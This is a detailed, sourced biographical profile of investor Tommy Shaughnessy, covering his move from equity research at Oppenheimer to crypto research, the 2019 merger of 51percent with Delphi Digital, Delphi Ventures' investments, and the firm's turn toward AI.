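# Tommy Shaughnessy: career at Delphi Digital and Delphi Ventures

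## From stock analyst to crypto researcher, up to the 2019 merger

Tommy (Tom) Shaughnessy is an American investor and former stock analyst. The profile page *Tommy Shaughnessy* from Blockworks, a crypto news and research company, lists him as founding partner of Delphi Ventures and co-founder of Delphi Digital. Delphi Digital began in New York in 2018 as a crypto research firm, and people now commonly use its name for the whole group of businesses that grew out of it. Delphi Ventures is the group's investment arm. Neither is connected to the life-sciences investor also called Delphi Ventures, founded in San Mateo in 1988, or to Delphi, a startup that makes "digital minds".

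Four terms help explain his career. Equity research is the analysis of listed companies to help investors decide whether to buy their shares. Venture capital is investment in young private companies or projects in return for shares or tokens. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. Bitcoin runs on the best-known one. Delphi Digital's *The State of Bitcoin* (2018) counted roughly 10,000 active "full nodes" on it that December. Full nodes are computers that each store the entire record and check new entries against the rules. A token is a tradable digital asset recorded on a blockchain, often issued by the project that uses it.

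### Micro-caps and Oppenheimer

The earliest public record of Shaughnessy's work concerns micro-caps, the smallest publicly traded companies. Few brokerages cover them, so investors have to do most of the sifting themselves. The Planet MicroCap Podcast (2015) introduced him that August as the founder of SecretCaps.com, in an episode devoted to stock screeners, which filter stocks by criteria the user sets. He discussed how he used them, how paid screeners differ from free ones, and how different screeners can show conflicting information. He had also just published a video lesson on the subject.

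The same programme links the founder of SecretCaps to the later crypto analyst. When Robert Kraft, host of the Planet MicroCap Podcast, interviewed Shaughnessy again in about 2018, he mentioned their first talk about screeners in his notes and wrote that Shaughnessy had since spent "a couple years" as an equity analyst at Oppenheimer, the New York investment bank and brokerage.

me.sh's *Tom Shaughnessy Jr*, an unsigned profile that reads like machine-written text, lists a finance degree from Rutgers Business School, a research internship at Dane Capital Management and contributions to Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish stock analysis. KANDO's *Mr Tom Shaughnessy*, a fuller biography, also lists a bachelor's degree in finance but does not name the university. The Rutgers, Dane Capital and Seeking Alpha details are therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

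At Oppenheimer, Shaughnessy worked on the cloud and communications team. According to KANDO, the team covered the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, the wireless carriers AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, and the companies that own data centres and phone towers. He built financial models of these companies and helped write long papers on technical subjects such as 5G and the move of network functions from dedicated hardware into software. me.sh lists his title as equity research associate, which at most brokerages means a junior analyst who works under a senior one. That title fits the duties KANDO describes better than "analyst", the title used in later introductions.

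KANDO also credits him with the Series 7, 63, 86 and 87 licences, which people who work at American brokerages earn by exam. The Series 7 lets its holder sell most kinds of securities, including shares, bonds and options. The Series 63 covers state securities law, and most states require it of anyone who deals with clients there. The Series 86 tests financial analysis and valuation, and the Series 87 tests the rules on publishing research. A brokerage analyst ordinarily needs both before putting his name to a report on a stock. The licences take effect only through a job at a registered firm. The exams are evidence of conventional training in stocks, but they conferred no standing in crypto, where token analysts had no equivalent exam to pass.

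Shaughnessy came to crypto through his work as an analyst of cloud companies. A cloud provider rents out computing power from its own data centres, while a blockchain network spreads its work over machines that many different people own. A cloud analyst therefore had reason to ask whether blockchain networks would become competitors or customers of the cloud companies. In 2018, according to KANDO's biography, Shaughnessy co-wrote a paper of more than 100 pages on that relationship, and Oppenheimer sent it to its institutional clients.

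The same year, Fierce Network's *Rise of blockchain may threaten FANG's internet dominance, Oppenheimer analyst says* summarised a client report that fits this description, by Tim Horan of Oppenheimer. Horan argued that the internet had started out decentralised but had fallen under the control of Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google, which he said accounted for 70% of network traffic and had captured nearly all the value. He thought blockchains could correct this because the users of such a network own and pay for its servers. He also expected blockchains to increase demand for cloud infrastructure, since businesses would run their blockchain applications on it, and he considered Microsoft the leader in selling that service. This was probably the paper Shaughnessy worked on, but the article's details do not confirm it, since Fierce Network named only Horan and gave no page count.

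The interplay between cloud and blockchain was also the subject of a panel at the bank's first conference on the technology, Oppenheimer's *Blockchain Summit*.

### 51percent Crypto Research

Shaughnessy left to start his own firm, 51percent Crypto Research, in mid-2018. Kraft's notes, which advertise the spring 2018 issue of a magazine as the latest, describe the firm as a recent venture. In a statement in BreakerMag's *Delphi Digital in Valentine’s Merger with 51percent Research* (2019), Shaughnessy said in February 2019 that he had published research "for the past six months", which suggests he began around August 2018.

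The business applied the format of brokerage research to tokens. In *Tom Shaughnessy*, his own listing on the new-products site Product Hunt, he offered long reports on particular projects, opinion pieces on the industry, and "detailed valuation models and actionable picks". He aimed these at analysts, hedge funds, asset managers, family offices (firms that manage a single wealthy family's money) and other investors. Episode notes in the podcast directory fyyd mention a report on Decred, a cryptocurrency with its own governance system and a treasury to fund its development, and another on the privacy coins Beam, Grin, Zcash and Monero. They also mention a discount code for listeners to the podcast he ran alongside the firm. Discount codes are an unusual way to attract hedge funds, so he was probably selling to individuals as well.

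Valuing tokens was the hard part, and it was the stated theme of his return to Kraft's programme. On 6 January 2019 he also discussed a related question on the Blockcrunch Podcast (2019), which was what institutional investors look at in a crypto asset that amateurs miss. A stock analyst can compare a share's price with the company's earnings, but Bitcoin has no earnings or cash flow, so anyone who wants a comparable measure has to build one.

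### The founding of Delphi and the merger

A group of analysts across town was working on the same problem. Anil Lulla had been a bond analyst at Bloomberg and then a leveraged finance associate at Deutsche Bank. He started Delphi Digital in mid-2018 "with four friends he met while working at Bloomberg ...", according to CoinDesk's *It's Not Just the Money, It's the People in Bitcoin* (2019). The Org's *Anil Lulla* puts his move from the bank in September. Acheson writes in *Delphi Digital*, a short CoinDesk company profile, that the motive was a gap in the market for institutional-quality crypto research.

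In one of Lulla's accounts of his resignation, summarised in ChainCatcher's *Dialogue with DephiDigital Co-founder* (2024), he and a colleague, Yan Liberman, quit together after bitcoin had fallen from $20,000 to $6,000. Their boss first thought they were joking, then told them the bank would take them back if the venture failed. Bitcoin's fall to that price happened in 2018, which gives reason to doubt that the firm was founded at the height of the 2017 boom, as Guzman reports in *Inside Crypto’s Next Inflection Point, According to Delphi Digital’s Anil Lulla* (2025).

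*The State of Bitcoin*, 59 pages long and dated December 2018, is a good specimen of what Delphi produced before Shaughnessy arrived. For a counterpart to the price-earnings ratio it took up a measure that other analysts had devised, the ratio of network value to transactions:

NVT = total market value of all bitcoins ÷ value of the transactions on the blockchain in a day

A high figure suggests that the price has run ahead of actual use. But speculators move coins around during a rally, which inflates the denominator, so the ratio tends to peak only when the crash is well under way. Delphi therefore preferred to divide by a 90-day average of transaction volume, but warned that even this depended on volume figures that were probably too high.

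The report's boldest claim was a forecast that bitcoin, then at $3,858, would reach its low by the first quarter of 2019. Delphi based this on a different method. Because the blockchain is public, Delphi could track the share of bitcoin that had not moved for at least a year, and it inferred from this that long-term holders had almost finished selling. Delphi conceded that the method had only a short history and disclosed that its research team owned bitcoin.

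On 14 February 2019 Delphi Digital and 51percent announced that they had merged. BreakerMag reported that it was an all-stock deal and that the combined company would keep the name Delphi Digital, but did not report how the two sides divided the shares. Shaughnessy said the merger would make the firm "the resource people instantly think of" for crypto research. In an interview with the business news channel Cheddar, quoted by CryptoGlobe (2019), he called the deal a sign of a maturing industry, spoke of the need to educate both traditional and crypto funds, and predicted that traditional and crypto firms would keep consolidating over the next 18 months.

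Anthony Pompliano, a partner at Morgan Creek Capital Management and one of bitcoin's most prominent promoters, joined the board in the same announcement. He said the market could not mature unless large investors had better access to this kind of research. His involvement was good publicity for two firms less than a year old. The timing also made some commercial sense. Token prices had been falling for months, but BreakerMag pointed out that money was still flowing to companies that sold services to crypto investors, such as Chainalysis, an analytics firm that had just raised $30 million.

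### Whether he co-founded Delphi

Shaughnessy is usually called a co-founder of Delphi Digital, which obscures this sequence. The Block's *Mapping out Delphi Digital's portfolio* (2021) lists Lulla, Liberman, Kevin Kelly, Medio Demarco and Shaughnessy as its 2018 founders. Pompliano's show, The Pomp Podcast, has introduced Shaughnessy as "the Co-Founder of Delphi Digital", even though Pompliano joined on the same day he did.

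Shaughnessy has a fair claim to the title. Delphi and 51percent were almost exactly the same age. BreakerMag contrasted an "already established" Delphi with a 51percent founded "only last year", but Delphi had also opened only the year before, and Lulla had worked there full-time for about five months. Shaughnessy brought in a company with its own subscribers and received shares for it, rather than simply taking a job. The firm's growth came after the merger. Delphi Ventures' website dates its investing from 2019 and describes the Delphi of 2018 as a research house, so he was present for nearly all of the group's expansion beyond research.

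Announcements at the time described the merger differently. Delphi's tweet, which CryptoGlobe reproduced, said that Shaughnessy and Pompliano were "joining the Delphi Digital team", and CryptoGlobe wrote that Delphi had "absorbed" the other firm. KANDO's biography says he founded 51percent "before merging and becoming a part of" Delphi. *The State of Bitcoin* came out in December 2018 under the names of Kevin Kelly, Anil Lulla and Yan Liberman, when Shaughnessy was still running another company that sold the same kind of product.

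CoinDesk's account of Lulla and four friends is weak support for The Block's list. Both come to five people, but Shaughnessy's biographies place him at neither Bloomberg nor Deutsche Bank. CoinDesk, writing ten months after the merger, most likely counted the partners at that time and attributed to all of them a history that only some shared. The group also uses the word "founder" loosely. Blockworks' *The Untold Story of Delphi Digital's Rise* presents Lulla, Liberman and José Macedo as "the founders of Delphi Digital", although Macedo is not among The Block's five.

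The title "co-founder" is accurate for the company formed by the merger, but not for the one Lulla and his colleagues opened in 2018. It is a reasonable shorthand, since Shaughnessy merged his own start-up into theirs when both were about half a year old. The Block's phrase "founded in 2018 by" is inaccurate for Shaughnessy because the company he founded that year was 51percent.

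## Delphi's three businesses and Shaughnessy's role in them

When Shaughnessy joined Delphi in February 2019, it sold research, but the sales did not cover its costs. Lulla described this period in July 2025 on Limitless, a podcast about AI, where he appeared with Liberman and Macedo. He said almost nobody paid for Delphi's reports in the first few years because few crypto investors then cared about fundamentals, meaning what a project does and earns rather than where its price is heading. He named the investment firm Multicoin as one of the first two real customers.

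Consulting kept the company going. Delphi helped design protocols, the software rules that govern a blockchain or an application on it. Designing a protocol that issues a token includes deciding how many tokens to create, who gets them and what holders may vote on. Lulla's examples of clients were Aave, a lending market; Lido, which pools customers' coins to earn rewards for helping run a blockchain; Axie Infinity, a game in which players own their creatures as tokens; and Yield Guild Games, which lends such creatures to players who cannot afford them.

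If Lulla is right, Shaughnessy's 51percent had hardly any buyers for its product. Lulla's "no one really paid us" is not literally true, since he also named customers. Still, 51percent probably brought Delphi more in readers and podcast listeners than in revenue.

### Research, investment and building

As of July 2025, Delphi had about 88 people across three companies, by Lulla's count. Lulla worked mostly on research and ventures, Liberman headed Delphi Ventures, and Macedo headed Delphi Labs, which built and incubated projects. EdgeIn's *Delphi Ventures*, a database entry that repeats the group's own description, dates Ventures to 2020 and Labs to 2021. The research arm serves more than 30,000 investors and venture firms, according to Solana Compass' *Delphi Ventures*, a 2026 directory profile.

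The three are formally separate companies, but they share a brand and some of their people. Lulla works across two of them, and Macedo has been introduced on The Delphi Podcast both as co-founder of Labs and as a founding partner of Ventures.

The case for keeping the three businesses together is that people in each can learn from the others' work. Lulla said Delphi's staff learned about a protocol by writing a report on it, although readers used to assume they already knew it well. They worked harder because they knew rivals and the protocol's own team would criticize the report in public. An investor who has done this kind of research has had their view of the project tested before buying its token.

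Macedo made a similar argument for building, saying that Delphi had learned things from it that it could not have learned any other way. Smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain, are often impossible to change after release, and anyone can exploit a mistake in them. He compared building them to making hardware, which requires long research beforehand and leaves little room for trial and error.

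The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. Axie Infinity and Yield Guild Games were consulting clients, and PipeSeed's investor database entry, *Delphi Ventures*, lists both among the firm's notable investments. Jeffrey Zirlin of Axie and Gabby Dizon of Yield Guild also invested in a Delphi fund in 2021. Subscribers were therefore getting research on blockchain games from a group that had advised the leading projects, invested in them and taken money from people who ran them. Legal separation does little to reduce this conflict while the same partners work in more than one company. Disclosure helps more, and Solana Compass notes that Delphi Ventures publishes a list of its crypto investments.

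### Shaughnessy as dealmaker and host

Shaughnessy worked on corporate development and partnerships for the group. His most public job was the podcast, which began as Chain Reaction, a show he ran alongside 51percent. It became The Delphi Podcast, which listed 479 episodes by June 2026.

Of the 25 most recent episodes on that list, the descriptions name Shaughnessy as host of 12, his colleagues as hosts of another 12, and nobody as host of the remaining one. Liberman and Piers Kicks, a partner at Delphi Ventures who mostly interviews game developers, come next with three each. Shaughnessy is clearly the main host, though the programme has become a group effort.

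The podcast also supports the investment business. On 5 May 2026 The Delphi Podcast's *Samed Düzçay* (2026) featured the founder of Tori, a protocol that earns returns from interest rate differences in emerging markets. Seven weeks later Delphi Ventures published an essay on why it had invested in Tori. Another guest, Austin Federa, co-founded DoubleZero, a fibre network for blockchains that Delphi had backed in March 2025. Such interviews are not independent coverage. They give a young company publicity, which a venture investor can offer in addition to money.

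Shaughnessy also interviewed founders and partners of other venture firms for *Crypto Venture Capital Series Hosted by Tommy Shaughnessy* (Shaughnessy, 2022). Four of the seven dated episodes came out within five days in July 2021, during that year's boom, and the last came out in November 2022. His guests were competitors, but they were also the people Delphi most often invested with. By PipeSeed's count, Delphi led only about 23% of the funding rounds it joined, so another firm set the terms in most of its deals, and good relations with those firms were valuable.

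Other media used him as a market commentator. Whittemore (2021) had him on *The Breakdown*, a daily crypto podcast, for its end-of-year series on 30 December 2021. Less than three years after the merger, Whittemore introduced the former analyst as a Delphi co-founder who "invests in early-stage innovation".

In March 2023, when bitcoin passed $28,000 for the first time since the previous June, Shaughnessy gave CoinDesk his outlook for the market and commented on a bet by the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. A Twitter user had offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation, and Srinivasan had accepted. Shaughnessy thought Srinivasan had studied past hyperinflations and saw "probably the best time for his call to action" about central banks and decentralised currencies. This was a generous reading, and Shaughnessy's firm held crypto. Srinivasan conceded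 in May, well before the bet was due to end.

### What Delphi Ventures owns

Sources give different starting dates for Delphi Ventures. The firm says it has invested since 2019, while The Block dates the launch of the venture arm to July 2020. Companies House, the British company register, records in *DELPHI VENTURES SPV 1 LLP* that the first officers of one of the firm's investment vehicles were appointed on 21 August 2020. The partners most likely began investing informally in 2019 and gave the activity its own name and legal form the following summer.

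Delphi Ventures invests mainly at the seed stage, a start-up's first substantial round, and in the Series A round that usually follows. Macedo said on Limitless that at this stage he bets on the founder, because the idea will change. He looks for early signs of unusual drive, and prefers a teenage record in video games or sport to a previous successful company, because other investors will already have priced in that success. The firm also helps start-ups design tokens, find a market and build a community of users, which is much the same work Delphi used to sell as consulting.

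Solana Compass says the firm was an early investor in Solana, a fast blockchain that competes with Ethereum, and in Uniswap and dYdX, two exchanges that run as software on a blockchain. F4 Fund's *Delphi Ventures*, a profile researched on 31 August 2026, also lists Ethereum, Aave, the blockchain Sei, and Ethena, which issues a token meant to hold the value of a dollar. Neither source gives the size of any position, so these best-known holdings may not be the largest.

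The number of investments is just as uncertain. Solana Compass lists more than 175, F4 Fund more than 140 crypto companies, PipeSeed 73 and EdgeIn only seven. F4 Fund's totals for company sales and stock-market listings are unusable here because it mixes in the unrelated health investor from San Mateo, crediting Shaughnessy's firm with companies such as Tandem Diabetes. It also counts the $28 million that DoubleZero raised from all its investors as Delphi's own investment.

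### Whose money it invests

Delphi Ventures says that it prefers to invest "our own internal capital" and that it is "not open to or looking for any outside investors". Most venture firms instead raise a fund from pension schemes, endowments or wealthy families, charge a yearly fee and keep a share of the profits. A firm that invests its own money doesn't have to account to anyone else for its returns or publish them.

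The statement is broadly right, but outsiders have taken part in some deals. In October 2020, five new members joined Delphi Ventures SPV 1, including the investment firms Kubera Labs and Youbi Capital. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, is a company that exists to hold a particular investment, which lets several parties share one deal. A later vehicle, SPV 13, has 16 officers and had net assets of about £711,000 at the end of 2024, according to Endole's *Delphi Ventures SPV 13 Masterfile LLP*. In this type of British partnership, the term "officers" covers members.

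Delphi also ran a fund with outside backers. The Block's *Crypto firm Delphi Digital launches 'on-chain' NFT fund* (2021) described Delphi InfiNFT, which the firm managed jointly with a pseudonymous collector called Gmoney. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique token that usually represents a picture or a game item. The fund planned about 20 investments averaging $250,000 each, or about $5 million in total. Its backers included IDEO CoLab Ventures and several founders of crypto projects.

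The partners' preference for investing their own money may have started as a necessity. Macedo recalled on Limitless that when Delphi Ventures began, "it was really hard to raise". The partners seem to have looked for outside capital, found little, and later had enough of their own not to need it.

### The reported $500 million fund

PipeSeed says Delphi Ventures closed a first fund of $110 million in September 2021 and launched a second of $500 million in April 2022. It gives no source and names no investor. If the firm did have $610 million in funds, its description of its outside capital as coming from a few partners in single deals would be badly misleading.

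American filings offer a partial check. Delphi Ventures is an exempt reporting adviser, a fund manager that gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limited information instead of registering in full. A manager with this status can still run a large fund, because one exemption, for managers who advise only venture capital funds, has no size limit. The funds that such a manager reports are more informative than the status itself.

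AUM13F's *Delphi Ventures General Partner LLC*, a website's copy of the filing data, lists ten of them. One is InfiNFT, which raised $5.0 million, exactly the amount implied by the 2021 plan. The other nine are deal vehicles, several named after the project they hold, such as Lido, dYdX and Avalanche. The largest is $7.4 million.

The website shows only the first part of a longer list. The deal vehicles appear alphabetically, from SPV 10 to SPV 18, and no "Delphi Ventures Fund I" is listed before them, where it would come. The entries are dated 31 March 2022, which is too early to include a fund launched in April but late enough to include one that closed the previous September. A fund could still be missing if it had another name or reported elsewhere.

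Other databases do not support PipeSeed's listing of a $500 million fund either. Venture Capital Archive puts the firm's assets at more than $200 million, also without a source, while Premier Alts' *Delphi Ventures* lists no funds at all. PipeSeed's records contain obvious errors, including a seed round in November 2025 that supposedly raised $1,000. The $500 million fund probably never existed, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the firm or of Shaughnessy's career.

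### The 10,000-fold return

The best-known claim about Delphi's investing comes from the same Limitless episode. The host, Ejaaz, opened by saying that his guests had raised $1 million for their first fund in early 2019, all from credit card debt and loans, and had turned it into "over 10 figures in value in a year and a half". The podcast app Metacast lists the episode as *Why the 10,000x Crypto Fund is Pivoting to AI*, released on 21 July 2025.

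The two figures differ by a factor of ten:

$1 billion ÷ $1 million = 1,000

$10 billion ÷ $1 million = 10,000

The smallest ten-figure sum is $1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. For the title to be correct, the sum would have to be $10 billion. Perhaps the title uses "over 10 figures" literally, to mean eleven, but people normally use the phrase for anything above a billion.

Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the dates. Eighteen months from early 2019 ends in the second half of 2020, before the crypto boom of 2021. Bitcoin roughly tripled in that time, whereas a portfolio would have had to grow by about 47% every month to multiply by 1,000, and by about 67% to multiply by 10,000.

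The claim is more plausible if the eighteen months began with the launch of the venture arm in July 2020, because that period includes the peak of the boom. Some tokens rose more than a thousandfold around that time. Solana's, for example, sold for about $0.22 in a public auction in March 2020 and traded near $260 in November 2021. But a whole portfolio gains that much only if nearly all the money went into such tokens at the start. Consulting fees, if Delphi invested them, would also have increased the value of its holdings without being a return on the original $1 million.

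No published accounts, priced list of positions or auditor's statement supports either number. The guests responded politely to the flattering introduction, Lulla with "Amazing intro" and Macedo by saying he appreciated it, but neither confirmed the numbers. The small shared vehicles are weak evidence against the $1 billion figure, because a firm with that much by late 2020 would not have needed partners' money for deals of this size in 2021, though it may have wanted their contacts.

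The partners plainly did well, since they kept investing for years without raising a large fund. A paper value of $1 billion at the height of the boom is possible but undocumented. Only the title of a podcast episode supports the 10,000-fold figure, and the host's own words, in their usual sense, need not mean a multiple that high.

### Who leads Delphi Ventures

In November 2022, Delphi's site introduced Shaughnessy's interview series with a line describing him as "Co-Founder and co-lead for Delphi Ventures". The group's later descriptions put one person, Liberman, in charge. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the firm's team page, Delphi Ventures' *Crypto Venture Capital*, list Liberman as managing partner, which normally means the head of a partnership, and Shaughnessy and Kicks as founding partners. On Limitless in July 2025, Lulla said that Liberman "heads up the ventures" and called Shaughnessy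 "one of our other venture partners and co-founders".

"Co-lead" may have been accurate when Delphi used it. AUM13F's copy of the SEC data lists Shaughnessy and Lulla, but not Liberman, among the people responsible for the firm's private offerings, and the only such offering it shows is InfiNFT. Shaughnessy therefore had formal responsibility for at least one fund in that period. Either the partners shared the leadership at first and later settled on Liberman, or the site overstated the role of its own programme's host. No announcement of a change has surfaced to show which is correct.

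Shaughnessy's current role is clearer. He is one of the senior partners of Delphi Ventures, which Liberman runs. Solana Compass in 2026 and F4 Fund at the end of August both list Liberman as managing partner and Shaughnessy as founding partner. F4 Fund is unreliable on other details, but its team list matches Delphi's own.

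## How Shaughnessy and Delphi turned to artificial intelligence

Delphi came to artificial intelligence through crypto. Its first AI investments were in decentralized AI, in which models are trained or run on computers owned by many parties instead of in one company's data centres. A blockchain often records what each machine did and pays its owner in tokens. Shaughnessy already knew the data-centre business from covering cloud companies at Oppenheimer.

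### When the turn happened

Delphi's partners give different dates for the firm's turn to AI. On Limitless in July 2025, Lulla described AI taking hold at the firm "over the past two years", which suggests mid-2023. The same month, Shaughnessy opened the Delphi Podcast episode *José Macedo and Pondering Durian* by saying that Delphi had invested more than $25 million where crypto and AI meet "over the past three years", which would put the start in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

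Funding records fit Lulla's date better. *Crypto Investments by Delphi Digital*, a list on the crypto data site DefiLlama, shows no AI companies among Delphi's 2023 deals. The first it shows is IO.net, a network that pools graphics chips from many owners, in March 2024. The list may be incomplete, since the site asks readers to report missing rounds.

| Year | Rounds on DefiLlama's list | Rounds with a link to AI | Companies |
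|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 0 | none |
| 2024 | 17 | 6 | IO.net, 0G Labs (three rounds), Grass, Pond |
| 2025 | 16 | 7 | Ambient, Inference Labs, Questflow, Almanak, 375ai, TrueNorth, TestMachine |

This broad count includes companies such as TestMachine, which uses AI to find flaws in smart contracts. DefiLlama lists only five of Delphi's 73 investments under AI. Investors tend to announce rounds months after agreeing to them, so Delphi may have made its first AI investments in 2023. Shaughnessy's "three years" was probably approximate.

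In the autumn of 2024, Delphi Digital ran Crypto x AI Month, a free online event with more than 20 panels over three weeks, and published four reports on decentralized AI alongside it. Shaughnessy joined the closing roundtable with Macedo, Liberman, the investment associate Can Gurel and a pseudonymous analyst called Pondering Durian.

### Shaughnessy's AI interviews

Shaughnessy did his most visible work on AI as a podcast host. Nine of the 25 most recent episodes that The Delphi Podcast listed in June 2026 dealt mainly with AI, and he hosted seven of those.

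Four of the seven were with the founders of crypto projects. Gensyn links computers around the world into a network for machine learning. Ambient is a blockchain that runs on proof of work, the system in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations. Unlike Bitcoin's calculations, which have no other use, Ambient's run an AI model. TAOFU helps raise money for "subnets" of Bittensor, a network that pays people in tokens for AI work and gives each kind of task its own subnet. Dev.Fun lets people who cannot program build applications on Solana by describing what they want to an AI.

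Delphi held a stake in at least one of the four. DefiLlama lists Delphi, a16z crypto and Amber Group as investors in Ambient's $7.2 million seed round of 31 March 2025. Shaughnessy's episode presented Ambient as "fresh out of stealth", so it publicized the launch of a company his own firm had backed. F4 Fund lists a Delphi investment of the same size and month, but in Ambient Finance, an unrelated crypto exchange.

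DefiLlama lists no Delphi investment in Gensyn, TAOFU or Dev.Fun, but it would not show tokens that the firm or its partners had bought on the open market. According to the podcast's standard disclaimer, the host and members of Delphi Ventures "may personally own tokens or art" mentioned in an episode. The disclaimer doesn't list specific holdings or mention company shares, so a listener could not learn from it alone that Delphi had a stake in Ambient and apparently none in Gensyn.

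Shaughnessy also interviewed Sam Lehman, a principal at the investment firm Symbolic Capital, about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. Separate computers can generate those attempts with little communication, so the method's revival interested people working on decentralized AI. Symbolic had invested alongside Delphi in 0G Labs the year before, so Lehman belonged to the same circle of investors as many of the show's guests.

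Shaughnessy went well beyond crypto in *Mike McCormick*, an episode of The Delphi Podcast released on 9 October 2025. McCormick had left a large venture firm to start Halcyon, a nonprofit that helps experienced founders and officials move into AI safety and security. Halcyon later added a venture fund. By McCormick's count, it had helped start 16 organisations and companies, which had raised about a quarter of a billion dollars. One was Goodfire, whose tools trace what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer.

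Much of the conversation was about risk. Shaughnessy asked whether an angry researcher could get a chatbot to help make a bioweapon, and at what point restrictions on AI would start to prevent useful inventions. McCormick described a retreat where he had asked AI leaders to stand on a grid to show whether they wanted AI development to be faster or slower, and more or less centralized. Shaughnessy thought the slower half was "just out of the question".

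He was also looking for investments, and he saw Goodfire as proof that there was "a big universe for you to invest in" beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. This interest in investing was the closest he came in the interview to explaining why he moved into AI. Macedo has more than once described his own sudden conversion, but Shaughnessy did not describe one, nor did he link his interest in AI to his earlier work on cloud companies.

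The next three interviews credited to him on the podcast's list returned to crypto. They covered the threat of quantum computers to bitcoin, a Solana start-up programme, and the rivalry between Solana and the exchange Hyperliquid. In June 2026, he appeared as an AI commentator on the crypto podcast Unchained. The podcast's newsletter *Happy 10th Anniversary!* advertised an interview in which its host, Laura Shin, asked him why open-source AI was gaining ground and whether the biggest AI companies' finances could work.

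No AI investment is publicly tied to Shaughnessy personally. His investor profile on Signal, a database run by the venture firm NFX, lists crypto and gaming deals such as Sei, Anoma and the online game Cambria. The records list the AI deals under Delphi's name and do not identify the partner who proposed them.

### The accelerators and Delphi Intelligence

Delphi Labs took up AI in 2024, after Macedo read *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could match human experts within a few years. Macedo said on Limitless that he had already been using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, but had been too busy with crypto to see how much AI mattered. Soon after he read the essay, Labs wrote a thesis on where crypto and AI overlapped and began looking for companies to help.

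Delphi moved into artificial intelligence through accelerators, programmes that give a group of start-ups a few months of advice and contacts. Delphi Labs ran the first with NEAR, a blockchain whose co-founder Illia Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Macedo said that Polosukhin's network had attracted very strong founders. The second, with the investment firm cyber.Fund, ended in about May 2025. According to DefiLlama, both partners also invested alongside Delphi, cyber.Fund in Pond, Questflow and TrueNorth, and NEAR in Pond.

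Macedo valued the accelerators partly as training for Delphi. Labs was used to smart contracts, which do exactly what their code specifies. An AI model can answer the same request differently each time, which makes it hard to give every user the same experience. He said developers had no standard way to test for consistency.

Delphi Intelligence followed in July 2025. PANews' *Crypto research firm Delphi Digital launches free AI research platform Delphi Intelligence* (2025) reported the launch on 16 July, citing Forbes. It said the site drew on a "two-year AI accelerator", probably a garbled reference to the two programmes, since the timeline in Macedo's account allows for only about one year.

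Pondering Durian, who leads the publication, saw a gap between highly technical papers and quick newsletters. He planned to fill it with long weekly reports, the first of which covered video models, reinforcement learning and AI web browsers. Delphi gave the reports away, although it sold its crypto research. The return was supposed to come from investing, because the reports would teach the partners about the field and bring founders to them. Shaughnessy ended his introduction to the launch episode by inviting early-stage founders seeking funding to contact him or anyone else on the team.

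### AI and robotics holdings

Among Delphi's crypto AI investments, 0G Labs raised by far the most. It is building a blockchain to store AI models and their training data. DefiLlama lists Delphi as an investor in 0G's $35 million round of March 2024 and again that November, when 0G announced a $40 million seed round and a $250 million token sale. Delphi had invested $25 million in all its crypto AI deals combined by July 2025, so it must have contributed only a small part of the total 0G raised. That spring The Delphi Podcast hosted 0G's founders.

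Gurel also interviewed the chief executive of 375ai, which collects data from a network of sensors, before the company's $5 million funding round in October 2025. DefiLlama lists Delphi as an investor in that round.

The evidence for Delphi's AI investments outside crypto is weaker. Solana Compass and F4 Fund both list Apptronik, which makes humanoid robots; Neuralink, which makes brain implants; and Sophont, which develops medical AI, as Delphi investments. Neither directory gives the size of a stake or cites an announcement by the companies. Apptronik and Neuralink were already well known and raising large sums, so a small holding in either would not show that Delphi could spot AI companies early.

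Sophont would be a better test, but databases differ on which Delphi invested in it. VCBacked lists the crypto firm as an investor in the September 2025 deal, while Mass Investor Database's *VC Delphi Ventures* attributes the $9.22 million round to the life-sciences investor of the same name. The crypto firm is more likely, since two other directories list Sophont alongside that firm's robotics and brain-implant holdings, though F4 Fund has confused the two Delphis elsewhere.

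Solana Compass also puts the firm's "deep tech" portfolio, which covers AI, robotics and similar fields, at nearly 200 teams. These cannot all be direct investments, because the same profile gives a total of just over 175 direct investments in the firm's whole history. The figure may include companies that Delphi owns indirectly through other investors' funds.

### "Paying tuition"

In July 2025, Macedo said on Limitless that he thought Delphi had an edge over other investors in crypto AI. In the rest of AI, he said, it had no edge and had made only "a couple of investments." "We're sort of paying tuition right now," he said. He hoped Delphi would have an edge there, and start investing faster, in 12 to 24 months.

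Liberman agreed that Delphi lacked an edge, though he thought patience and the partners' varied backgrounds would help. He had not decided whether Delphi should back AI start-ups early, when a payoff could take too long, or pay more for larger companies with a clearer future. Macedo thought skill at judging founders carried over from crypto, but that an investor who did not understand the field could fall for a charismatic fraud.

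Part of the plan was to invest in young AI fund managers and learn from the deals they saw. Macedo thought a first-time manager could have an advantage. In October, Shaughnessy confirmed that Delphi was investing in AI both directly and through funds. He did not say whether Halcyon's fund was one of them.

Macedo's window runs from July 2026 to July 2027, so it was still open in December 2026. Delphi had more specialised staff by then. Solana Compass reports that Rawson Haverty leads AI investing, August Sayn-Wittgenstein covers neurotechnology, and an AI system called Bob helps assess projects that apply for funding. The firm had also published a plan for investing in brain-computer interfaces.

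Macedo had also started a podcast series on emerging fund managers. One guest, Michael Dempsey of the venture firm Compound, said on The Delphi Podcast that his firm's research advantage had faded once anyone could put an academic paper into ChatGPT. That was awkward for Delphi, which was counting on research for an edge in AI.

Delphi Digital's *The Decade Ahead*, an essay by Pondering Durian, shows most clearly how far the firm's thinking had moved. F4 Fund dates it to June 2026, but the current text covers events up to late November. He writes that Delphi Ventures' thesis had been "heavily wedded to crypto" because the partners expected debt, ageing populations and political division to weaken existing institutions, and wanted to back a parallel system. AI now seemed likely to raise productivity enough to rescue those institutions, so Delphi would also back the best people working inside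 the existing system while continuing to invest in crypto.

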